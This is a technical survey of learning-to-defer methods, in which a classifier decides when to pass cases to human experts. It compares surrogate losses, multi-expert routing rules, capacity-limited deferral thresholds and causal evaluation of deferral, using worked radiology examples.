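The second step fails for the joint softmax loss, which can't fall below 2 on a case the expert gets right. Mozannar and colleagues constructed an example with four groups of cases, in which each label can score highly on only one group. The expert is right only on the largest group, which has three eighths of the cases and shares a label with the smallest group, which has one eighth. The error-free solution defers the largest group and scores the shared label highly on the smallest. But the joint softmax loss is lower if the network scores that label highly on the largest group and guesses on the smallest.

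RealizableSurrogate is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution, but a convex loss with the same guarantee for linear models would contradict the hardness result. On error-free artificial data, gradient descent reached zero training error. Mozannar and colleagues also tried 1,000 noisy cases for which the best possible error was 7.5%. The integer program reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and the joint softmax loss 21.4%. The integer program is therefore worth its running time when the dataset is small and linear models are suitable.

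The outputs of RealizableSurrogate do not reveal the expert's accuracy. If the image determines the label, the best deferral output is 0 whether the expert is right 20% or 80% of the time. Developers who need α(x) have to fit a separate model.

For deep networks, Mozannar and colleagues mix the loss with ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier also learns from deferred cases. They use validation data to choose the proportions. Most of their results on real data come from this mixture, which no longer has realizable consistency.

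### Both kinds of consistency in one loss

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether RealizableSurrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proved that it is. The proof covers a family of losses that come from another way of writing the system loss. If d(x) is the action the system takes, the team's error on one case is

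$$\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{I}[d(x)\neq y]\;+\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\mathbb{I}[d(x)\neq y\text{ and }d(x)\neq\perp]$$

When the expert is wrong, only the true label avoids an error. When the expert is right, either the true label or deferral does. Replacing the two conditions on d(x) with a decreasing function Ψ of the acceptable outputs gives

$$\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\,\Psi(p_y)\;+\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp)$$

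With Ψ(t) = −log t, this is RealizableSurrogate without the factor of 2. The joint softmax loss comes from another exact way of writing the system loss, which puts "the true label" and "defer" in separate terms and rewards both. The two losses differ because the smooth function replaces the error count in different places.

It is easiest to see why the family is consistent with Ψ(t) = 1 − t. At a fixed x, the expected loss is

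$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,p_k-\alpha\,p_\perp$$

The outputs sum to 1, so the loss is lowest when all the output goes to the action most likely to be right, which is the action the Bayes rule chooses. The proof for the logarithm is harder because the best outputs are usually spread over several actions.

The version with Ψ(t) = 1 − t is also consistent for other costs of deferral between 0 and 1, but the paper does not prove this for the logarithm. That makes it a candidate when deferral has a cost, though the experiments did not include one. A practical weakness is that cases where the network is confidently wrong have little effect on training, because the derivative of p_y with respect to its own score is p_y(1 − p_y), which is almost zero in those cases.

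### What an H-consistency bound adds

Unlike either kind of consistency, an H-consistency bound applies to every model in a limited class H, whatever the data, and before training has reached the minimum. For the logarithmic version it has the form

$$A+G\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,(B+G')}$$

A is how far the model's system loss exceeds the lowest the class allows, and B is the same quantity for the training loss. G and G′ are the minimisability gaps for the two losses. Each gap is the difference between the lowest average loss any single model in the class can reach and the lowest average loss possible if a different model could be chosen for each input. Both gaps are zero when the class contains all functions, so in that case the bound implies ordinary consistency.

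A loss can have an H-consistency bound and still fail on an error-free problem because of the gap G′. In the example with linear models for adults and children, the best pair defers all the adults and makes no errors. The joint softmax loss has an H-consistency bound, but it still includes a penalty for adults whose labels the classifier can't fit. No single linear model can reduce this penalty as far as a different model for each scan could, so G′ is above zero, and the bound allows some errors even if training reaches the minimum and B = 0. For RealizableSurrogate, G′ is zero in this example, and the bound then guarantees an error-free team. In ordinary classification, the corresponding gap disappears whenever an error-free model exists, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency.

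The bounds are more useful for comparing losses than for certifying a system. When both gaps are zero, they guarantee a system loss within one percentage point of the best only if the average training loss is within 0.00005 of its minimum.

### Comparisons on the same data

Three of the studies tested their losses on the same collection of tweets. The table gives the team's error in per cent.

| Study | Softmax | One-vs-all | Best loss from the study itself |
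|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 8.7 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Each study's own loss came first, though by only 0.02 points in the last row, and the order of the two older losses varies. Differences in tuning may explain some of this. For example, Mozannar and colleagues tuned the weight w in the softmax loss, while Verma and Nalisnick kept it at 1 in their own comparison, where one-vs-all did better on tweets.

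The 2024 study also used the COMPAS data on reoffending and CIFAR-10H. On these datasets, the new versions of the loss beat the best older method by 0.16 and 0.05 points, less than the variation between runs. Their clearest advantage was on CIFAR-10H, where two of them left 77% of the images to the model, compared with 64% to 68% for the other losses, at similar accuracy.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested a simpler method, a confidence threshold in the style of Chow's rule. It was the best of seven methods on four of the nine tasks with human answers, including the tweets, and the RealizableSurrogate mixture was best on three. On the noisiest version of ImageNet-16H, the threshold had an error of 24.4%, the mixture 24.5%, one-vs-all 26.8% and softmax 29.3%. Each ImageNet-16H test set had only about 240 images, so one percentage point is two or three images.

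With a simulated expert who knew exactly five CIFAR-10 classes, the threshold's error was 25.3%, compared with 20.5% for the mixture and 21.5% for softmax. Modelling the expert reduced the error because the expert's strengths were extreme and easy to infer from the image. Before choosing among losses, developers should therefore check on held-out cases whether a(x) predicts their expert's errors better than a constant does. If it doesn't, a confidence threshold may be enough.

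If it does, the choice depends on the size of the model, the price of deferral and whether anyone needs the estimate of α:

| Method | Guarantee | Estimate of α | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint softmax, w = 1 | Consistent | Can exceed 1 | Underfits when deferral has a price; can fail with small models | Baseline for large networks |
| One-vs-all | Consistent | Between 0 and 1 | Label outputs don't sum to 1; underfits when deferral has a price | Few classes, when staff need the expert's estimated accuracy |
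| Asymmetric softmax | Consistent; also covers the classifier alone | Between 0 and 1 | Classifier trains on deferred cases too | Accurate experts who are not always available |
| Threshold correction | Close to optimal if both estimates are accurate | Between 0 and 1 | Poor with linear models | Many classes and a price that may change |
| Deferral score trained after the classifier | Consistent for the fixed classifier | None | Classifier can't adapt to the expert | Fixed price and a classifier with poor probability estimates |
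| Integer program | Fewest training errors for linear models | None | Slow; can overfit | Small datasets |
| RealizableSurrogate | Consistent and realizable-consistent | None | Not convex | Small models with a specialised expert |
| Same family, Ψ(t) = 1 − t | Both, also for other deferral costs | None | Learns slowly from confident errors | Small models when deferral has a price, after a trial |

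## Choosing among several experts

Most hospitals have more than one radiologist, so the system has to decide who reads a deferred scan as well as whether to defer it. Write J for the number of experts, m_j for expert j's answer and α_j(x) for that expert's accuracy. As with one expert, the Bayes rule takes whichever action is least likely to be wrong, but there are now K + J actions, one for each label and one for each expert:

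$$\text{defer to }\arg\max_j \alpha_j(x)\ \text{ if }\ \max_j\alpha_j(x)>\max_k\eta_k(x),\quad\text{otherwise answer }\arg\max_k\eta_k(x)$$

The best expert can change from case to case. Suppose half of the 300 unclear scans are possible fractures and half are possible pneumonias. The radiologist in the running example is right on 90% of both. A new colleague is right on 98% of the possible fractures but only 70% of the possible pneumonias, which averages 84%. A system that compared only average accuracies would send all 300 scans to the radiologist, who would get 270 right. If the colleague reads the possible fractures and the radiologist reads the possible pneumonias, the team gets 147 + 135 = 282 right.

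Adding an expert can't lower the accuracy of the Bayes rule, since the rule can ignore them, but it may not raise accuracy either. If four experts are each right 80% of the time on a case, deferring to any one of them gives 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of any three would be right 89.6% of the time. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2026) extends learning to defer to consulting several experts on a case, with a system that learns how many to consult each time.

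### One softmax for all the experts

In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2023), Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick extended the joint softmax loss by giving each expert a deferral output:

$$-\log p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{I}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{\perp j}(x)$$

They extended the one-vs-all loss in the same way. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* credits them with proposing the first consistent losses for this setting and showing that an earlier mixture-of-experts method was not consistent.

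The calculation is the same as before, except that the denominator now includes every expert's accuracy. The best outputs are η_k / (1 + Σα_j) for the labels and α_j / (1 + Σα_j) for the experts. The table shows the earlier three-class example with one expert and with four identical ones.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
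| Best outputs, one expert | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.444 |
| Best outputs, four experts | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.190 |

Deferring is right in both cases, and class 1 still has twice the output of class 2, so a perfectly trained network would make no mistake. But the gap between their outputs has shrunk from 0.167 to 0.071. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When More Experts Hurt* that the smaller gap makes the best label harder to identify in practice, so the classifier underfits.

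The number of correct experts also changes how much each case counts in training. If c experts are right, the loss has 1 + c logarithms, each of which pushes down the scores of all the other actions. A case that six of eight experts get right therefore weighs seven times as much as one that every expert gets wrong. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that cases with many correct experts tend to be easy. A case that only one specialist gets right has a weight of two, even though the choice of expert matters most there.

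Liu and colleagues measured how adding experts affected error on ImageNet, using simulated dog experts. Each expert was right on 85% of images from five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Each new expert covered new breeds, so a larger pool was strictly more capable. Yet the softmax system's error rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with twenty, and the one-vs-all system's error rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

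A likely reason for the one-vs-all result is that all the scores share the network's earlier layers. Each new expert adds another full-weight term to the training of those layers, which leaves less of their capacity for predicting the labels. Shrinking outputs can't explain the result, because the best one-vs-all outputs are η_k and α_j however many experts there are.

### Repairs that keep the shared outputs

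Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), rewards only one expert per case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. If it chose the highest-scoring expert regardless of correctness, the loss would jump when a tiny change in the scores moved a correct expert ahead of a wrong one, because this would suddenly add a term to the loss. PiCCE switches only between correct experts, whose scores are equal at the moment they swap places, so its loss doesn't jump.

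The denominator of the optimal label outputs becomes 1 + V, where V is the probability that at least one expert is right, so the denominator can't exceed 2. In the three-class example, the output for class 1 is 0.333 if the four experts always give the same answer and 0.300 if their errors are independent.

With PiCCE, the softmax system's error on the dog images stayed between 41.3% and 42.1% for every pool size. On MiceBone, which has real annotators, going from two experts to eight raised the ordinary softmax error from 15.2% to 16.7% and lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%. On Chaoyang, error rose even with PiCCE, from 1.2% to 2.0%, but it rose more with the ordinary loss, from 1.3% to 3.4%.

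PiCCE's weakness is that it penalizes correct experts who aren't chosen. In a softmax, raising one output lowers the rest, so training pushes these experts' scores down as if they had been wrong. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score than an equally good colleague can be chosen on the cases both get right, which widens the gap and makes the same choice more likely next time. In an artificial test of this effect by Montreuil and colleagues, a system trained with PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases that both the specialist and other experts got right, while a system trained with their own loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

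The scores of the other experts also stop measuring accuracy. Take two radiologists with independent errors, one right on 90% of some kind of scan and the other on 85%. The one-vs-all version of PiCCE correctly learns 90% for the better one. For the other, it learns the chance that the better one is wrong and the other is right, which is 8.5%. If the better radiologist goes on leave, the system will have no usable estimate of the other one's accuracy.

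Liu and colleagues proved that PiCCE is consistent if one expert is strictly the best on every input and adding that expert to any group of the others raises the chance that somebody in the group is right by more than adding any alternative expert would. An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. A certain kind of scan comes from patients with pneumonia (45%), tuberculosis (45%) or something else (10%). Radiologist A always answers "pneumonia" and B always answers "tuberculosis", so each is right 45% of the time. C can tell the two diseases apart in two cases out of three and is right 60% of the time, so the system should choose C. But A and B together cover 90% of the patients, and PiCCE's expected loss is lowest when they get all the deferral output and C gets none. The team is then right 45% of the time, however much data it has.

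Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, avoid picking a winner. Their loss adds up the outputs of all the correct actions:

$$1-p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{I}[m_j=y]\,p_{\perp j}(x)$$

This extends the Ψ(t) = 1 − t loss for one expert and keeps both kinds of consistency. The logarithmic version does not extend to several experts, because the true label's term in the formula behind this family has a coefficient of 1 − c, which is negative once two experts are right. With a logarithm, the network could then lower its loss without limit by ruling out the true label. The version without a logarithm avoids this problem but still learns slowly from confident errors. When Montreuil and colleagues used it to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on about 10% of images, no better than guessing.

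Cao and colleagues' asymmetric softmax also gives valid estimates for several experts, but its expert estimates depend on the label scores, so errors in predicting whether the experts will be correct disturb the classifier during training. Suppose the system gives each of twenty experts an 80% chance of reading an image correctly, and all of them misread it. The experts' part of the gradient adds up to 20 × 0.8 = 16, which the loss divides among the labels below the top one, while the ordinary correction to a label score is at most 1.

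### A separate probability for each expert

Montreuil and colleagues' own solution is to take the experts out of the softmax. The class probabilities p_k come from a softmax over the K labels alone, and each expert gets a separate estimate a_j(x) between 0 and 1. The decoupled loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{I}[m_j=y]\log a_j(x)+\mathbb{I}[m_j\neq y]\log\big(1-a_j(x)\big)\Big)$$

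where β sets how much each expert counts in training. The system defers to the expert with the highest a_j if that estimate exceeds the largest p_k. With one expert and β = 1, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction in 2022, so the new contribution is mainly the analysis of larger pools.

For any β above zero, the expected loss is lowest when p_k = η_k and a_j = α_j. In the three-class example, the best outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the labels and 0.8 for each expert, whether there is one expert or forty. A correct expert's score rises whatever the other experts answered. No expert's answer directly affects the label scores.

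The guarantee is a bound on the team's excess error. Let L be the system loss, T the expected training loss, and L* and T* their lowest possible values. Then

$$L-L^*\;\le\;\max\left\{2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt{2/\beta}\right\}\sqrt{T-T^*}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. At each x, the excess training loss is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. There is one for the class probabilities and one, multiplied by β, for each expert.
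2. Pinsker's inequality turns these divergences into a limit on the largest error in any estimated probability.
3. Acting on the estimates costs at most twice that largest error. In the worst case, the best action looks worse than it is by that amount and the chosen action looks better by the same amount.

If β is at least 1/4, the constant is 2√2, or about 2.8, for any number of experts. For the joint softmax loss, Montreuil and colleagues give a constant of √(2(J + 1)), which is 2 with one expert and 8 with 31. The difference matters less than these figures suggest, because T − T* adds up the estimation errors for all the experts. If the error is the same for each expert, the experts' share of T − T* grows in proportion to J, so the bound still grows with √J.

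The bound also assumes that the network can represent any function. With linear models that share no parameters, minimizing the decoupled loss is the same as training the models separately, and the resulting system would make the same 80 errors on the scans of adults and children.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the simulated experts were largely redundant because they shared a source of randomness, so they tended to be right on the same images. The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent.

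| Loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

Only the decoupled loss beat the classifier alone, by about one point. PiCCE was stable as the number of experts grew, which supports Liu and colleagues' main claim, but its combination of classifier and experts did worse than an ordinary classifier alone.

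On CIFAR-10H, with real people's answers, the decoupled loss had the highest team accuracy for pools of 5, 10 and 20 people. The methods differed less clearly in classifier accuracy. With ten people, it was 89.2% under the decoupled loss, 89.0% under PiCCE and 88.8% under the ordinary softmax loss. Only the asymmetric softmax had a sharp drop, from 89.0% with five people to 47.0% with twenty.

The result on Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data, is harder to count as a success. The experts were five trained models, and choosing perfectly among them would have been 9.8 points more accurate than using the best single model. The team reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone, but the classifier inside the team reached 94.1%. If the figures for the team and its classifier both cover all the test cases, the team would have done better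 by never deferring.

The inventors of the decoupled loss ran all of these comparisons, and their artificial tests target weaknesses they had already identified in competing methods. Liu and colleagues did not test the decoupled loss. The closest outside evidence is Narasimhan and colleagues' favourable result for the same loss with a single expert. The decoupled loss is a sensible first choice for a large network and a pool of experts, as much for its simplicity as for its results.

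### Choosing an expert without training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, object that a trained deferral system is tied to the experts it was trained with. Their method works with any existing classifier and needs only a table comparing each expert's past answers with the true labels.

The method starts with conformal prediction, which turns the classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. In its simplest form, developers run the classifier on labelled cases it was not trained on and record the probability it gave to each true label. They then pick a cutoff that, say, 99% of those probabilities exceed. For a new case, the set contains every label whose probability is above the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set includes the true label about 99% of the time.

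If the set has one label, the system gives that answer. If it has several, the system defers to the expert with the highest accuracy on past cases where both the true label and that expert's answer were in the set. When the set is {cat, dog}, for example, it picks whoever is best at telling cats from dogs, even if that person is bad at recognising trucks. If the set is empty, it picks the expert with the best overall record.

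Whether to defer depends only on the classifier's uncertainty, as in Chow's rule, and the experts' records only determine who gets the case, so this is not the Bayes rule. The score can also be misleading because it leaves out answers that fall outside the set. Someone who sees 20 cats and dogs, labels ten correctly and calls the other ten deer would score 100%.

On CIFAR-10H, the best version of the method reached 99.6% accuracy with a classifier that was right on 92.4% of images by itself. Sending every image to the worker with the best record among those who had labelled it gave 98.95%. The method deferred 63% of the images. Bary and colleagues report up to eleven times fewer questions per person consulted, but this depends on dividing the deferred images among CIFAR-10H's more than 2,500 workers. A hospital that deferred 63% of its cases to three radiologists would give each of them a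 much larger share.

These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Bary and colleagues report results for the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy, and they built each worker's table from all of that worker's other answers, about 20 per class. With around 15 per class, one version of the method fell below the 98.95% benchmark, though that benchmark relies on full knowledge of the workers. They did not compare the method with any trained deferral system. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases with the same label, so it would not detect that a radiologist struggles only with blurred scans.

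The method's practical advantage is that adding a radiologist requires only a new table, and removing one requires no changes. With a joint softmax, either change alters the correct outputs for every other action, so the network needs retraining. The decoupled approach requires less retraining, because developers can freeze the classifier and the shared layers, fit one new a_j(x) to the newcomer's recorded answers, and leave everything else unchanged. This takes more answers than a table of overall accuracy, but it can learn which scans within a class the newcomer reads well.

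## Setting the deferral rate and testing the team

The Bayes rule defers every case on which the expert is more likely than the model to be right, however many there are. A radiologist with time for 150 scans can't read all 300 unclear ones, so the system has to choose which to defer, even though deferring any of them would help.

### A threshold on the gain

Deferring a case raises the expected number of correct answers by α(x) − c(x), the gain. If the expert can take at most a share b of the cases, the best rule sets a minimum gain, as Okati and colleagues proved. Otherwise the system might defer a case with a gain of 5 percentage points and keep one with a gain of 20, and swapping them would add 0.15 correct answers on average without taking any extra time. The rule is

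$$r(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \alpha(x)-c(x)>\tau$$

where τ is the smallest number, zero or above, that keeps the share of deferred cases within b.

In the running example, the gain from deferring is 20 points on unclear scans and −4 on clear ones. If the expert has room for only 150 unclear scans, the team gets 679 clear scans, 135 deferred unclear scans and 105 of the remaining unclear scans right. The total is 919, 30 more than the classifier alone. The threshold can't select these 150 by itself, because all 300 unclear scans have the same gain. Any τ below 0.2 defers them all and τ = 0.2 defers none, so the system has to choose among them at random. Exact ties are rare when a model estimates the gain separately for each scan.

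The threshold should not fall below zero, even if the expert has time to spare. If the radiologist had time for 500 scans and the system sent that many, 200 of them would be clear scans, and the team would get 941 right instead of 949. The threshold also shows how many correct answers one more expert reading would add. In the running example, each reading beyond 150 adds 0.2 correct answers, so five readings prevent one error, but readings beyond 300 prevent none.

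Developers set the threshold τ on validation cases, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do it. If expert time is unlimited, developers can try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest team accuracy. If the classifier has to keep 85% of cases, they set τ to the 85th percentile of the estimated gains. With 1,000 validation scans, the true deferral rate at that threshold will typically differ from 15% by about one percentage point, and the number of deferrals also varies from day to day. With both sources of variation, a day with 1,000 scans has about a one-in-six chance of more than 166 deferrals. A department that can't read more than 150 a day needs a higher threshold or a queue for the excess cases.

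### Why not defer the least confident cases first?

Sending the expert the cases on which the classifier is least confident is simpler, because it doesn't require a model of the expert. But some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 300 unclear scans are blurred and half show overlapping shadows, with these invented accuracies:

| Unclear scans | Number | Classifier right | Expert right | Gain |
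|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 150 | 102 (68%) | 123 (82%) | 14 points |
| Overlapping shadows | 150 | 108 (72%) | 147 (98%) | 26 points |

The totals are the same as before, 210 for the classifier and 270 for the radiologist. If the radiologist can read only 150 scans, deferring the least confident cases first sends them the blurred images, and the team gets 910 right. Deferring the scans with overlapping shadows instead gives 928. Picking 150 of the unclear scans at random gives 919, so ranking by confidence does worse than random selection here.

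Limited time also affects the choice among several experts. Leitão and colleagues point out that if one fraud analyst is better than the rest of the team at everything, that analyst should take only the cases where the others are most likely to err. Suppose two radiologists each have time for 100 scans, and there are 100 subtle scans and 100 plain ones. The first radiologist is right on 98% of the subtle scans and 95% of the plain ones, and the second on 70% and 93%. A rule that considers one scan at a time would send all 200 to the first radiologist. If the first takes the plain scans and the second takes the subtle ones, they get 165 right. If they swap, they get 191 right. The system therefore has to assign the whole batch together. Saketos and colleagues cite work by Alves and colleagues (2024) that does this, with a workload limit for each expert.

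Leitão and colleagues also warn that a jointly trained classifier can perform badly if the expert's available time falls. In the earlier example of 600 adults and 400 children, the classifier trained only on children would misread every adult scan. If the radiologist has time for only 300 of the adults, the team gets 700 of the 1,000 scans right. With the separately trained classifier, the team gets 920 right even if the radiologist reads only 200 scans, so that classifier is safer when staffing is uncertain.

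### Cases that wait in a queue

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how busy the expert is. Saketos and colleagues let it depend on how many cases are already waiting. In their model, a language model answers at most one question per round, and the system either returns the answer or queues the question for experts. A wrong answer adds a penalty of 1, each expert review adds a fixed penalty, and each waiting question adds a small penalty per round.

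Deferring a question also makes later ones wait longer. The full price of deferral with q questions waiting, M(q), is therefore the review charge plus the expected increase in all future costs. The best policy defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than that price:

$$1-c(x)>M(q)$$

In the experiments, the penalty was 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. These figures give M(q) = 0.25 + 0.03(q + 0.65)/0.35 for the last round. With an empty queue, the system defers answers with less than a 69% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 44% with three questions waiting and to 9% with seven. No earlier round has a threshold above 69%.

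The model assumes that experts are always right, so this is a reject option whose penalty for deferring changes with the queue. If experts can err, deferring also adds an expected loss of 1 − α(x), and the condition for deferring becomes α(x) − c(x) > M(q). This is the same threshold on the gain as before, except that τ rises with the queue. The model leaves out the possibility that a long queue may also tire the expert and lower α(x).

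The system has to learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. It sees the true answer only for questions it defers, and only after the expert has reviewed them. A simple running average can therefore go badly wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, there is a 22% chance that its first three reviewed answers are all correct. The estimate would then be 100%, the system would stop deferring at that level, and there would be no more reviews to correct the estimate.

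Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, instead acts on a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. The bound starts at zero, so the system defers early questions and collects labels. The bound then rises as evidence of good answers accumulates. With K confidence levels and T rounds, the extra loss compared with a policy given the true accuracies grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

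The experiments tested KL-PBD with small Qwen language models on mathematics and medical exam questions, using simulated experts. The confidence level was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. A version that treated the share of agreement as the accuracy had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning version. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was informative, that version was competitive with KL-PBD. Versions that ignored the queue generally did much worse when questions could pile up.

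### What a test should report

Because the amount of expert time varies, a test should measure the team's accuracy at many levels of coverage. The table shows the number of correct readings in the running example, with unclear scans split into those that are blurred and those with overlapping shadows.

| Scans deferred | Largest gain first | Least confident first | Random scans |
|---|---|---|---|
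| 0 (classifier alone) | 889 | 889 | 889 |
| 150 | 928 | 910 | 894 |
| 300 | 949 | 949 | 899 |
| 500 | 941 | 941 | 905 |
| 1,000 (expert alone) | 921 | 921 | 921 |

Modelling the radiologist gives 18 extra correct readings at 150 deferrals but no benefit at 300, so the most useful comparison is at the deferral rate the hospital can sustain. Developers should set the threshold before they look at the test data, because the threshold that performs best on that data does so partly by luck.

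The table also contains the baselines a learned rule has to beat, which are the classifier alone and the expert alone. The classifier should be an ordinary one trained on all cases, because one that has specialised during joint training makes the baseline unfairly weak. Beating both baselines doesn't show that modelling the expert helped, since a plain confidence threshold, which did well in Mozannar and colleagues' tests, can also beat them.

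Accuracy is a poor summary of performance when the condition is rare. In one British screening dataset of 25,856 women, 414 had breast cancer. Answering "no cancer" every time would be right for 98.4% of the women but miss every cancer. Screening studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of ill patients a system detects, separately from specificity.

Testers should check the calibration of both accuracy estimates and of the difference between them, because the deferral rule acts on the difference. They can group held-out cases by estimated gain and compare each group's average estimate with how much more often the expert was right than the classifier. This takes a lot of data. If the classifier and the radiologist make independent errors on 150 unclear scans, an estimate of a true 20-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The check also requires the expert's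 answers on cases the classifier would normally keep, which a deployed system doesn't collect unless it sends the expert a random sample of them.

### Measuring the effect of deferring

In the running example, deferral raises the team's accuracy from 88.9% to 94.9%, or 6 points. This figure averages over 700 scans that the classifier answers in any case. On the 300 scans that change hands, the improvement is 20 points. Palomba and colleagues call this second figure the average treatment effect on the deferred, by analogy with medical trials. Being deferred is the treatment, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. The two figures are linked by

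$$\text{accuracy of the team}-\text{accuracy of the classifier}=\text{deferral rate}\times\text{effect on deferred cases}$$

Palomba and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting only the left-hand side, though that is still the right measure of how much the whole service improves. The effect on deferred cases measures what the expert's time achieves, and it can be negative for a group of patients even when the team as a whole improves.

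Developers can often run the classifier on deferred cases too, because this takes very little compute. They can then compare the classifier's answer with the expert's on each case, without further assumptions about why the system deferred those cases. A drug trial doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on one artificial and four real datasets. The table gives the effect on deferred cases for the most accurate method on each real dataset.

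| Dataset | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 1.9 points with every image deferred, 26.5 with a tenth deferred |
| Tweets | 1.9 points with every tweet deferred, 29.5 with a tenth deferred |
| Chest X-rays | Highest at 20.9 points, with a fifth deferred |
| Galaxies | Negative at coverage below 70%; 6.8 points with a fifth deferred and 9.6 with a tenth |

If the effect of deferring grows as the system defers fewer cases, the system is probably ranking them well. But an effect of 26.5 points on a tenth of the images raises the team's accuracy by only 2.65 points. The estimated effect on tweets is probably too high, because the annotators who served as the expert had also set the labels.

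On the galaxies, the model was much more accurate than the person (84.3% against 74.3%, according to an earlier draft of *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*). The data are compatible with a modest benefit from deferring a few galaxies, as well as with none, so they don't establish Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation. The two positive estimates had p-values of 0.047 and 0.036, but Palomba and colleagues corrected for 665 tests, so a result needed a p-value below 0.000075 to count as significant.

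The same calculation works for subgroups. On the chest X-rays, the effect for male patients reached 26.2 points with a fifth of the images deferred. The effect for female patients was positive but smaller, and not statistically different from zero. Palomba and colleagues infer that deferral benefits men but not women, but establishing a difference would require testing the gap between the two effects directly. The test set was also small, with about 880 images and so fewer than 200 deferred images for both sexes together. The result is a good reason to collect more data on women before using the system.

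Sometimes the classifier's answers on deferred cases are missing, for instance because an outside auditor can't obtain them. Conversely, a hospital that introduces a model into a service previously run by doctors no longer has the doctors' answers on the cases the model keeps. When answers are missing, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. If neither the classifier's accuracy nor the experts' accuracy jumps at the threshold, the two groups are alike except for who answered them, so the difference in accuracy estimates the gain from deferring cases at the threshold.

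This estimate can also be used to check the threshold. If the gain is positive, deferring slightly more cases would help; if it is negative, the system already defers too many. On the artificial data, the estimated gain was −36 points at 20% coverage, near zero at 40% to 50%, and as high as 49 points at higher coverage. Team accuracy was highest where the gain was near zero, as expected. When expert time is short, though, even a well-set threshold will have a positive gain, because the hospital can't defer every case that would benefit.

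The method needs many cases close to the threshold, and most of its estimates on the real datasets were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both versions of the analysis assume that deferring one case doesn't change the outcome of another, which is false when deferred cases share a queue or tire the radiologist who reads them.

### Asking the expert instead of deferring

A deferral system uses either the model's answer or the expert's, so it can't combine what the two know. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example in which this is costly. There are four equally likely conditions, and two yes-or-no facts about a patient determine which one the patient has:

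| | Second fact: no | Second fact: yes |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: no | Condition 0 | Condition 2 |
| First fact: yes | Condition 1 | Condition 3 |

The model receives only the first fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor gets only the second, from the patient's spoken history. Each can narrow the four conditions to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. Every deferral rule therefore has an accuracy of 50%, because it only chooses which of them answers. If the doctor entered the second fact into the model, the model would be right every time.

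The example depends on the doctor not knowing the first fact. A doctor who could also see the vital signs would make no errors, so deferring every case would give perfect results. Radiologists see the scan that the model receives, so the advantage of combining the two depends on whether the model extracts something from the image that they miss.

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative learning to ask. It combines an ordinary classifier with an enriched model that receives both x and the expert's input, which could be a diagnosis, a degree of certainty or an extra test result. When the expert's time is limited, the best rule again uses a threshold. The system asks the expert when the enriched model's expected loss is lower than the ordinary classifier's by more than τ. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model outputs the expert's diagnosis unchanged.

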